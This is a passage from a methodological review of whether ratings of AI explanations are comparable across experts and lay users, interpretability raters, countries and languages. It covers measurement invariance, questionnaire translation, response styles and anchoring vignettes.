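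The study didn't test measurement invariance, and ten people per group would have been too few for a useful test. With groups that small, a test would detect even the 0.6-point shift in the bank's completeness item only about one time in three. No published study appears to have tested invariance between experts and lay users for ratings of AI explanations.

Giving experts and lay users the same questionnaire doesn't show whether they share a standard if they rate different explanations. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave the System Causability Scale to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who had used a model to diagnose skin conditions, and to 104 lay people, who had used one to play blackjack. The skin model was right on 70% of the images in the study, while the two blackjack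 models had accuracies of 99% and 81%. Any difference in ratings could therefore come from the people, the task or the model.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians rated how understandable and how actionable three types of explanation were. No two clinicians reached even moderate agreement on any type. Across all clinicians, those who found an explanation more understandable also tended to find it more actionable, with correlations above 0.45. But for one type, the correlation was only 0.17 among emergency doctors and 0.27 among clinicians with less than ten years of experience.

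The lower correlations in some subgroups could mean that those doctors distinguish "understandable" from "actionable" more than others do, which would be a difference in construct. But the p-values imply only about 50 ratings in each of these subgroups, so chance could partly explain the lower correlations. A factor model fitted to several items on each topic would test this better, though it would need many more clinicians.

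Other studies point more clearly to differences in what people need from an explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows developers who built a system to predict the risk of cerebral palsy in infants. Clinicians wanted explanations they could compare with their own judgement, not the technical explanations of the model that the developers had expected them to want. The developers therefore considered showing which parts of a video had raised the predicted risk. A questionnaire about how well an explanation describes the model would not have measured what these clinicians cared about.

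The word "trust" may cause a similar problem. In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, users of health apps would often accept advice that came with a simple reason or a credible source. One doctor said they would rely on their own judgement even if the AI's prediction was correct. For the doctor, agreeing to "trust" the system could mean giving up a professional responsibility that the app's users don't have. A survey could ask separately whether the system is usually right and whether the respondent would act on its advice, to help show whether the groups disagree about the system or about their own roles.

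Experts' ratings can still track real benefit. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians who found the explanations more helpful also saw their error fall more in the stage with explanations (helpfulness had a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). The p-value implies a sample of only ten, so the true relation could be much weaker. Still, the near-zero correlation among Nimmo and colleagues' lay users may not carry over to people who know the task well.

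*Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (2022) proposes classifying an explanation by which group it satisfies when experts and novices disagree. An explanation that satisfies only the expert is "specialized", and one that satisfies only the novice is "invalid". The "invalid" label is sensible when the expert has spotted an error. But the rule assumes that both groups use the same standard for satisfaction, so it would also reject a correct explanation that an expert merely found too brief.

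Simulated users can't replace human participants in comparisons of experts and lay users. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated explanations while playing different roles. They generally gave the lowest ratings as end users and tended to give higher ones as developers and data scientists. The twenty human users showed the opposite pattern. That sample is too small to establish which pattern is typical, but the simulated ratings can't settle it either, because they show only how language models predict such people would answer.

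### Expert users of interpretability tools

Experts don't always judge explanations more strictly than lay users. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of two interpretability tools, including SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method. Ehsan and colleagues cite this as evidence that data scientists trust SHAP too much, and suggest that the AI students' faith in numbers may help explain why. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) likewise reports that a large proportion of surveyed data scientists over-trusted explanations, especially from widely used tools.

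That research had no lay group, so it can't show that data scientists are more trusting than other people. But it does suggest that knowledge of AI could make someone stricter about completeness and that familiarity with a tool could make them more lenient about accuracy. If so, researchers would have to measure AI knowledge and tool familiarity separately and show every participant some explanations known to be wrong. Adding a fixed number of points to every expert's rating would not correct for expertise.

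Data scientists may also rate an explanation on someone else's behalf. *Gamut*, a study of professional data scientists, found that they interpret models for several reasons and tailor explanations to particular audiences, balancing simplicity against completeness. One data scientist might judge whether an explanation has enough detail for debugging the model, while another might judge whether it has enough for a client meeting. Stating the purpose in the question would remove this ambiguity.

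The choice of raters matters in interpretability research too, where researchers try to describe what individual parts of a neural network respond to. Many now use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into "features" that are meant to be easier to describe. The people who judge these features vary widely:

| Study | Who judged the features or neurons |
|---|---|
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) | Two of the paper's own authors |
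| *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) | "Crowdworkers" from an online group of machine learning researchers |
| *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| *C²R* (2026) | Three people recruited at a university, with high-school-level English |
| *From Input to Output* (2026) | Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders |
| *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) | Five medical experts |

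In the first study, the two authors set what they call a relatively high bar for calling a feature interpretable. In the second, machine learning researchers gave randomly chosen features an average of 52.8 out of 100. We can't tell from these results whether crowdworkers would have been more generous, because the two teams used different features and asked different questions.

Some of these teams asked people to predict when a feature would be active, a question with a correct answer. The average prediction of the five medical experts was right for 27 of 30 passages, though the researchers had drawn the features from the 60 that scored highest for interpretability. On such tasks, experts in AI may have little advantage. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), experts and lay people didn't differ significantly in how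 well they predicted what activates parts of an image classifier. The type of example image they saw affected their accuracy far more. But the reported statistics imply only 23 participants, too few to rule out a large difference between the groups.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) repeated an image classification study with 11 machine learning experts. The experts, like the earlier lay users, did better with similar images from the training data than with heatmaps. A review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found only one other study of AI expertise and heatmaps. In that study, experts relied on the heatmaps more than people with less experience did, but the task was finding bugs, which is closer to experts' work.

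Interpretability research would be a good place to test whether experts and lay people share a standard. Interpretability researchers and lay people could rate the same descriptions of a model's features, then use them to predict when each feature is active. If the researchers gave lower ratings than lay people who predicted equally well, the most likely reason would be that the researchers had stricter standards, since neither group would have learned more from the descriptions. The features would have to be about everyday topics, so that nobody could predict well just by knowing the subject.

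## Whether ratings keep their meaning across cultures and languages

Comparing countries raises the same problems as comparing engineers with lay users, and translation adds another. Suppose the bank opens branches in Italy and translates both its lists of features and its questionnaire. If Italian customers give lower ratings than Irish ones, the lists may be less useful to them. But the lists may also be worded awkwardly in Italian, a questionnaire item may be harder to agree with in Italian than in English, or Italians may use the rating scale differently.

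### Who takes part in user studies

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022, along with 34 literature reviews of such studies. They sorted samples by whether people came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries.

| What Peters and Carman counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
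| User studies with no sign of awareness that culture might limit their results | 193 of 206 | 94% |
| User studies that did not report participants' country or region | 99 of 206 | 48% |
| Studies with only WEIRD participants, among those that reported it | 87 of 107 | 81% |
| Studies with only non-WEIRD participants, among those that reported it | 9 of 107 | 8% |
| Studies that generalised beyond the people they sampled, among those that reported it | 75 of 107 | 70% |
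| Literature reviews that did not mention cultural differences in what people need from explanations | 28 of 34 | 82% |
| Literature reviews that did not comment on WEIRD sampling | 32 of 34 | 94% |

The 81% figure is based only on the studies that reported where participants came from. Even if none of the other 99 studies had an exclusively WEIRD sample, which is very unlikely, the share would still be 42% of all 206. The search covered only papers in English, so it may have missed work, especially from China.

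Few of these studies could have compared countries, since 82 of the 107 that reported participants' backgrounds named a single country or region. Studies with broad conclusions were no more likely than the others to have mixed samples.

### Internal and external explanations

Peters and Carman think this matters because people from different cultures tend to explain each other's behaviour differently. In several psychological studies, people from individualist cultures, such as the United States, mostly cited a person's beliefs, attitudes or character. People from collectivist cultures, such as India, Korea and China, more often cited external factors, such as social norms or economic circumstances. To explain why a man robbed a bank, one person might mention his greed and another his poverty.

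In 183 of the 206 studies, researchers focused on internal explanations, which claim to show what happened inside the model. Some of these describe the system as if it had a mind. For example, one learning app tells students that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. Peters and Carman suggest an external explanation instead, such as telling students that the exercise matched most other users at that level. They argue that people in collectivist cultures may find internal explanations less satisfactory and less trustworthy.

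They also say that "we currently lack the data" to know whether this is true. Only seven of the studies considered explanations that mention things like social rules or context, and none compared people's responses to the two kinds.

The argument is plausible, but people may not explain machines the way they explain each other. A customer who blames a robbery on poverty may still want to know which figures counted against their own loan application. The bank's list also blurs the distinction, because debt is both an input to the model and part of the customer's economic circumstances.

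An experiment would have to give the same information in both versions, which some of Peters and Carman's examples don't do. In one pair, the internal explanation states the system's confidence, while the external one mentions the system's task instead. If Korean participants preferred the external one, it would be unclear whether they liked the external framing or just didn't care about confidence.

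If Peters and Carman are right, some differences in ratings between countries reflect real differences in needs. Korean customers might mark the bank's list as incomplete because it leaves out the bank's lending policy. Peters and Carman also cite a study in which Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations than American participants did. The same short list could therefore get a lower rating for detail in Malaysia than in the United States, even if the rating item worked perfectly in both countries.

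Peters and Carman warn against taking the division into two types of culture too literally. Doing so risks stereotyping people, and every country contains people who don't fit its type. They suggest recording each participant's nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and cultural values, then checking which of these best predicts responses to explanations. That would be better than assigning everyone their country's average. But questionnaires on cultural values also consist of ratings, so a tendency to agree with statements could create a spurious link between values and satisfaction.

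### A comparison of Germany and South Korea

In *The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception of the AI*, Said, Kang and Potinteu report a rare direct comparison of two countries. They had 297 people in Germany and South Korea evaluate a chatbot based on GPT-4, and varied the topic and the contextual information it provided. The Korean participants trusted the chatbot more, reported better experiences with it, and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Participants trusted the chatbot less on debated topics, such as migration, than on health or entertainment. The effects of topic and contextual information also depended on the country.

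The conference abstract gives the direction of these differences but not the averages or effect sizes, and it doesn't mention a test of measurement invariance. The Korean participants may well have had a higher opinion of the chatbot, but a greater readiness to agree with positive statements could also raise scores on all three measures. If each country had about 149 participants, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. On a five-point item with a standard deviation of 1, a habit of rating 0.3 points higher would be enough to produce a difference of about that size.

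The finding about topics is safer, because a national habit of giving high ratings should affect migration and health alike. The finding that contextual information worked differently in the two countries is harder to interpret. As with the bank's comparison of two explanations, a constant difference in ratings cancels out, but the size of the effect can be compared between countries only if people in both use an equally wide range of the scale.

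### Translating the System Causability Scale

Cross-cultural studies usually need questionnaires in more than one language. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the ten-item System Causability Scale into Italian. Two bilingual translators each produced a version independently, and the researchers reconciled the two. Another translator, who had not seen the original, translated the result back into English, and the scale's main developer checked this back-translation for errors.

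Fifteen experts then judged the Italian items using Lawshe's content validity ratio. They rejected one item, about whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations, because its ratio was 0.08, below the required 0.49. Finally, five students thought aloud while answering the remaining nine items, which led to only minor changes.

With 15 judges, 11 favourable votes give a ratio of 0.47 and 12 give 0.60, so the published ratios of 0.55 and 0.59 can't be right. The item on whether explanations help people understand causality has a reported ratio of 0.55. If the true value was 0.47, that item should have failed too.

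The Italian score is the sum of nine ratings divided by 45, while the English score is the sum of ten divided by 50. Both have a maximum of 1, but they aren't directly comparable. Someone who marks 4 on the nine shared items scores 0.80 in Italian. Their English score would be 0.74 if they marked 1 on the tenth item and 0.82 if they marked 5. Researchers can easily fix this by leaving the tenth item out of the English score.

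They would still have to check that the nine remaining items mean the same in both languages, and at least two may not. In one item of the first Italian version, users say that they could change the level of detail on request. After the expert review, the researchers reworded it to say roughly that users could adjust the detail according to "the requests received", which sounds as if someone else had made the requests. The researchers don't report translating the new wording back into English.

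The other problem remained after the back-translation. In the English scale, people rate whether they could use the explanations with their "knowledge base". The Italian item refers to "conoscenze di base", which usually means basic knowledge. A doctor who needed specialist knowledge to use an explanation could agree with the English item but not with the Italian one.

Translators disagree about how useful back-translation is. Talik, Talik and Grassini, who adapted a questionnaire on attitudes to AI for Poland, chose not to use it, arguing that a literal translation can come back into English correctly and still fail to convey the intended meaning. Instead, two people translated the items independently, and the best version was agreed on.

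Interviews can catch some of these problems, but five interviews are very few. If one in five Italian users misread an item, there would be about a one in three chance that none of the five students interviewed would have misread it.

A good translation doesn't establish measurement invariance, because translators and judges examine the wording, and invariance is about how people answer. The Italian for "sufficient detail" might be a good translation but set a slightly higher standard in everyday use. Researchers need answers from speakers of both languages to check this, and Attanasio and Mortezapour didn't compare Italian answers with English ones or run a factor analysis. They recommend using the scale with some caution until others have tested its reliability.

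Researchers could also show bilingual people the same explanation and randomly assign them to rate it using the English or Italian questionnaire. Any systematic difference in ratings would then come from the language of the questionnaire. Bilingual people may answer somewhat differently from other Italians, but the experiment would separate the effect of the translation from differences between countries.

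### Invariance tests of related questionnaires

No published study seems to have tested whether ratings of AI explanations are invariant across countries. The closest evidence comes from questionnaires about trust in technology, attitudes to AI and confidence in learning to use it.

| Questionnaire | Countries | People | Level of invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–Computer Trust Scale | Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia, Mongolia | 586 | Compositional, for three of ten pairs of countries |
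| AI attitude scale | Poland, United Kingdom, United States | 1,041 | Configural and partial metric, but not scalar |
| AI learning self-efficacy scale | Twelve countries on six continents | 13,796 | Scalar, but not strict |

*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) reports the weakest result. Participants watched a video about police use of facial recognition and rated their trust in such a system. The researchers first removed two of the 11 items because they worked badly in some countries. One of these items measured perceived risk well in Brazil and Estonia but had a reliability of zero in Mongolia.

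The researchers then tested compositional invariance. In their method, each score is a weighted sum of items, and the test checks whether two countries' weights produce practically the same scores. Only three pairs of countries passed for every construct: Singapore and Brazil, Singapore and Estonia, and Mongolia and Malaysia. No pair had equal averages on all constructs. People in some countries may really trust the technology more, so unequal averages don't by themselves show a measurement failure.

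Even for the three pairs that passed, the evidence doesn't show that average trust is comparable. The method doesn't test whether items have equal intercepts, so if people in one country rated every item half a point higher out of habit, the pair could still pass. The study also used convenience samples that differed in age and gender.

In *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale* (2025), Talik and colleagues tested a four-item scale in three countries. The loadings were equal across the countries except for the item on whether AI is positive for humanity. When they also required equal intercepts, the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by 0.025, more than their limit of 0.01. They advise against comparing average attitudes between the countries.

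The published averages suggest that the problem lies with one item, "I think I will use AI technology in the future". On a scale from 1 to 10, Americans rated it 1.31 points higher than Poles did, but they rated the other three items only 0.45 to 0.55 points higher. The items had similar loadings in Poland, so a difference in attitude alone should have shifted all four by about the same amount. People may expect to use AI because their employer requires it, whatever they think of it. The British and American answers also came from an earlier study, so some of the difference may reflect when people answered.

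The test may have been too strict. A model with equal loadings and intercepts should have 15 degrees of freedom, but the published model has 17. It may also have required average attitudes to be equal across countries, in which case a real difference between countries would have made the fit worse. This wouldn't explain why one item differs so much from the others, though.

The best result is from *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, in which Oksanen, Osma and colleagues asked people in 12 countries how confident they were that they could learn to use AI. Scalar invariance held narrowly, with the CFI falling by 0.009 against a limit of 0.01. Strict invariance failed because requiring equal error variances lowered the CFI by another 0.021. The same questionnaire did reach strict invariance across five samples within Finland.

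This is reasonable evidence that no single item works very differently in one country, but weaker evidence that the countries' averages are comparable. All five items begin with "I'm confident in my ability to" and have high loadings, which make the CFI less sensitive to differences in intercepts. The test would also miss a difference if people in one country were generally more willing to call themselves confident, because all five items would shift together.

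National differences don't seem inevitable for every item, but they are common enough to need checking. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* reports that its trust questionnaire passed every invariance test between men and women, but some intercepts had to be allowed to differ between nationalities.

None of these results can be transferred to the Explanation Satisfaction Scale or the System Causability Scale, because invariance depends on the particular items, translations and people. Respondents who answer questions about AI in general also have to imagine what they are rating, while people who rate an explanation have just seen it. If the explanation is a text, it has to be translated too, so an item might seem to work differently in Italy only because the Italian explanation contains a clumsy sentence. A heatmap with few words would avoid most of this translation problem.

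### Agreement and extreme answers

Two response styles are especially important in comparisons between countries: a tendency to agree with statements and a tendency to choose the end points of a scale. A simple model of both on a scale from 1 to 5 is

rating = 3 + b(t − 3) + a

Here t is the rating a person would give without any response style, a is their tendency to agree, and b is how far they stretch their answers away from the midpoint. Someone with no response style has a = 0 and b = 1. The table applies the model to a good and a bad explanation.

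| Response style | Good explanation | Bad explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Agreement (a = 0.4) | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Extreme answers (b = 1.3) | 4.3 | 2.35 | 1.95 |

Agreement cancels out when researchers compare the two explanations within a country, but extreme answers make the improvement seem 30% larger.

Reversed items can correct for a tendency to agree. Suppose a customer would give 3.5 to "The list is complete" and 2.5 to "The list leaves out important things". If their tendency to agree adds 0.4 to each answer, they give 3.9 and 2.9. Reversing the second answer turns 2.9 into 3.1, and the average of 3.9 and 3.1 is again 3.5. But the published versions of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and the System Causability Scale have no reversed items. Adding some wouldn't correct for a tendency to give extreme answers, which pushes the two answers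 in opposite directions. Reversing one then gives both errors the same sign, so they don't cancel in the average.

There is good evidence that response styles differ between countries, but it doesn't come from ratings of AI explanations. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did, and the Americans chose the end points most often. But these differences were small and didn't change the conclusions drawn from comparing average answers.

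The language of a questionnaire can also affect how people use its rating scale. In a 2006 study of 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that people gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English and more extreme answers in their native language. A study that uses English in one country and a translation in another could therefore create differences in response style. Letting participants choose their language, as the study of trust in facial recognition did, could create such differences within a country too.

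Response styles are hard to tell from real differences in the results from Oksanen and colleagues. On their seven-point scale, Brazilians averaged 5.74 per item and Japanese people 3.86. A preference for the midpoint can't explain the low Japanese average, because it would pull answers towards 4, which is above that average. If Brazilians stretched their answers away from the midpoint by a factor of 1.3, their average without this habit would be about 5.34, which would reduce the gap from 1.88 to 1.48 points.

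Extreme answers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a tendency to agree in Brazil or to answer modestly in Japan might explain much more of it. Sampling may also explain some of the gap, since the Brazilian sample somewhat overrepresented people with more education and better access to technology.

In all 12 countries, a positive attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of confidence in learning to use it. Response styles may also have strengthened this correlation, because people rated their agreement with positive statements on both questionnaires, and those who tend to agree with any statement would score higher on both.

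### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can estimate differences in how people use a rating scale by having everyone rate the same examples, called anchoring vignettes. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues used these in a survey on how much say people felt they had in government. People in China reported having more say than people in Mexico, where a competitive election had recently changed the governing party. But Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to fictional people with little influence. After King and colleagues adjusted for this, the Mexican respondents' ratings were higher than the Chinese respondents' ratings.

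For AI explanations, the anchors could be one poor and one good explanation of an imaginary loan decision. The next table uses invented averages for the bank's Irish and Italian customers.

| What customers rate | Irish customers | Italian customers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor anchor | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Good anchor | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The bank's own list | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Position of the list between the anchors | 60% | 50% |

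The Italians give the list a higher rating, but the Irish place it closer to the good anchor. The list's position is its distance from the poor anchor divided by the distance between the anchors, so for the Irish it is (3.2 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 60%. Two anchors correct for a constant shift and for a stretched or compressed scale. This correction works only if people use the scale evenly between the anchors, and it fails if many ratings are at the top. With enough anchors, researchers can avoid assuming even spacing by recording only which anchors each person rates above or below the list.

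Explanations of known correctness, such as Baer and colleagues' heatmaps, would make good anchors for some items. But people often can't tell how correct an explanation is, and many participants in that study thought they understood the AI even when shown the least correct heatmaps. If Irish and Italian customers differed in how often they mistook an incorrect heatmap for a correct one, their ratings of it would differ even if they used the scale the same way.

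The researchers should therefore tell people what the system did. The bank could describe a simple system that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. One anchor would give the correct reason, that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and the other would give a false reason, their postcode. Everyone could then judge both anchors without working out the rule. The bank would also need an intermediate anchor, such as an explanation that mentions debt but not income, to check whether people use the scale evenly.

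One of the two remaining assumptions is that people in both countries see a given anchor as equally good, which psychometricians call vignette equivalence. This is reasonable for an item about accuracy if everyone knows the rule, but doubtful for an item about satisfaction, because a correct explanation can still leave out what someone wants to know. If Italians needed more context than the Irish, they would be less satisfied with the good anchor too, and the adjustment would remove part of a real difference. Anchors of known correctness are therefore much better for comparing judgements of accuracy than for comparing satisfaction.

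The other assumption, response consistency, is that people rate the anchors in the same way as the real explanation. Customers might rate their own bank's list more politely than one from an imaginary system. They might also judge the real list more harshly if the bank has refused them. The bank could reduce both problems by having people rate the list for another imaginary applicant, without saying which explanation comes from its own system.

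Some failures of these assumptions would be visible in the data. If most Irish customers preferred the correct anchor and most Italians preferred the wrong one, the anchors clearly wouldn't mean the same thing to both groups. If both groups ranked the anchors in the same order, that would be some evidence that the assumptions hold, but Italians could still see a smaller difference between the anchors. Asking people in their own language why they chose their ratings would help show whether they were judging the explanation's accuracy or something else.
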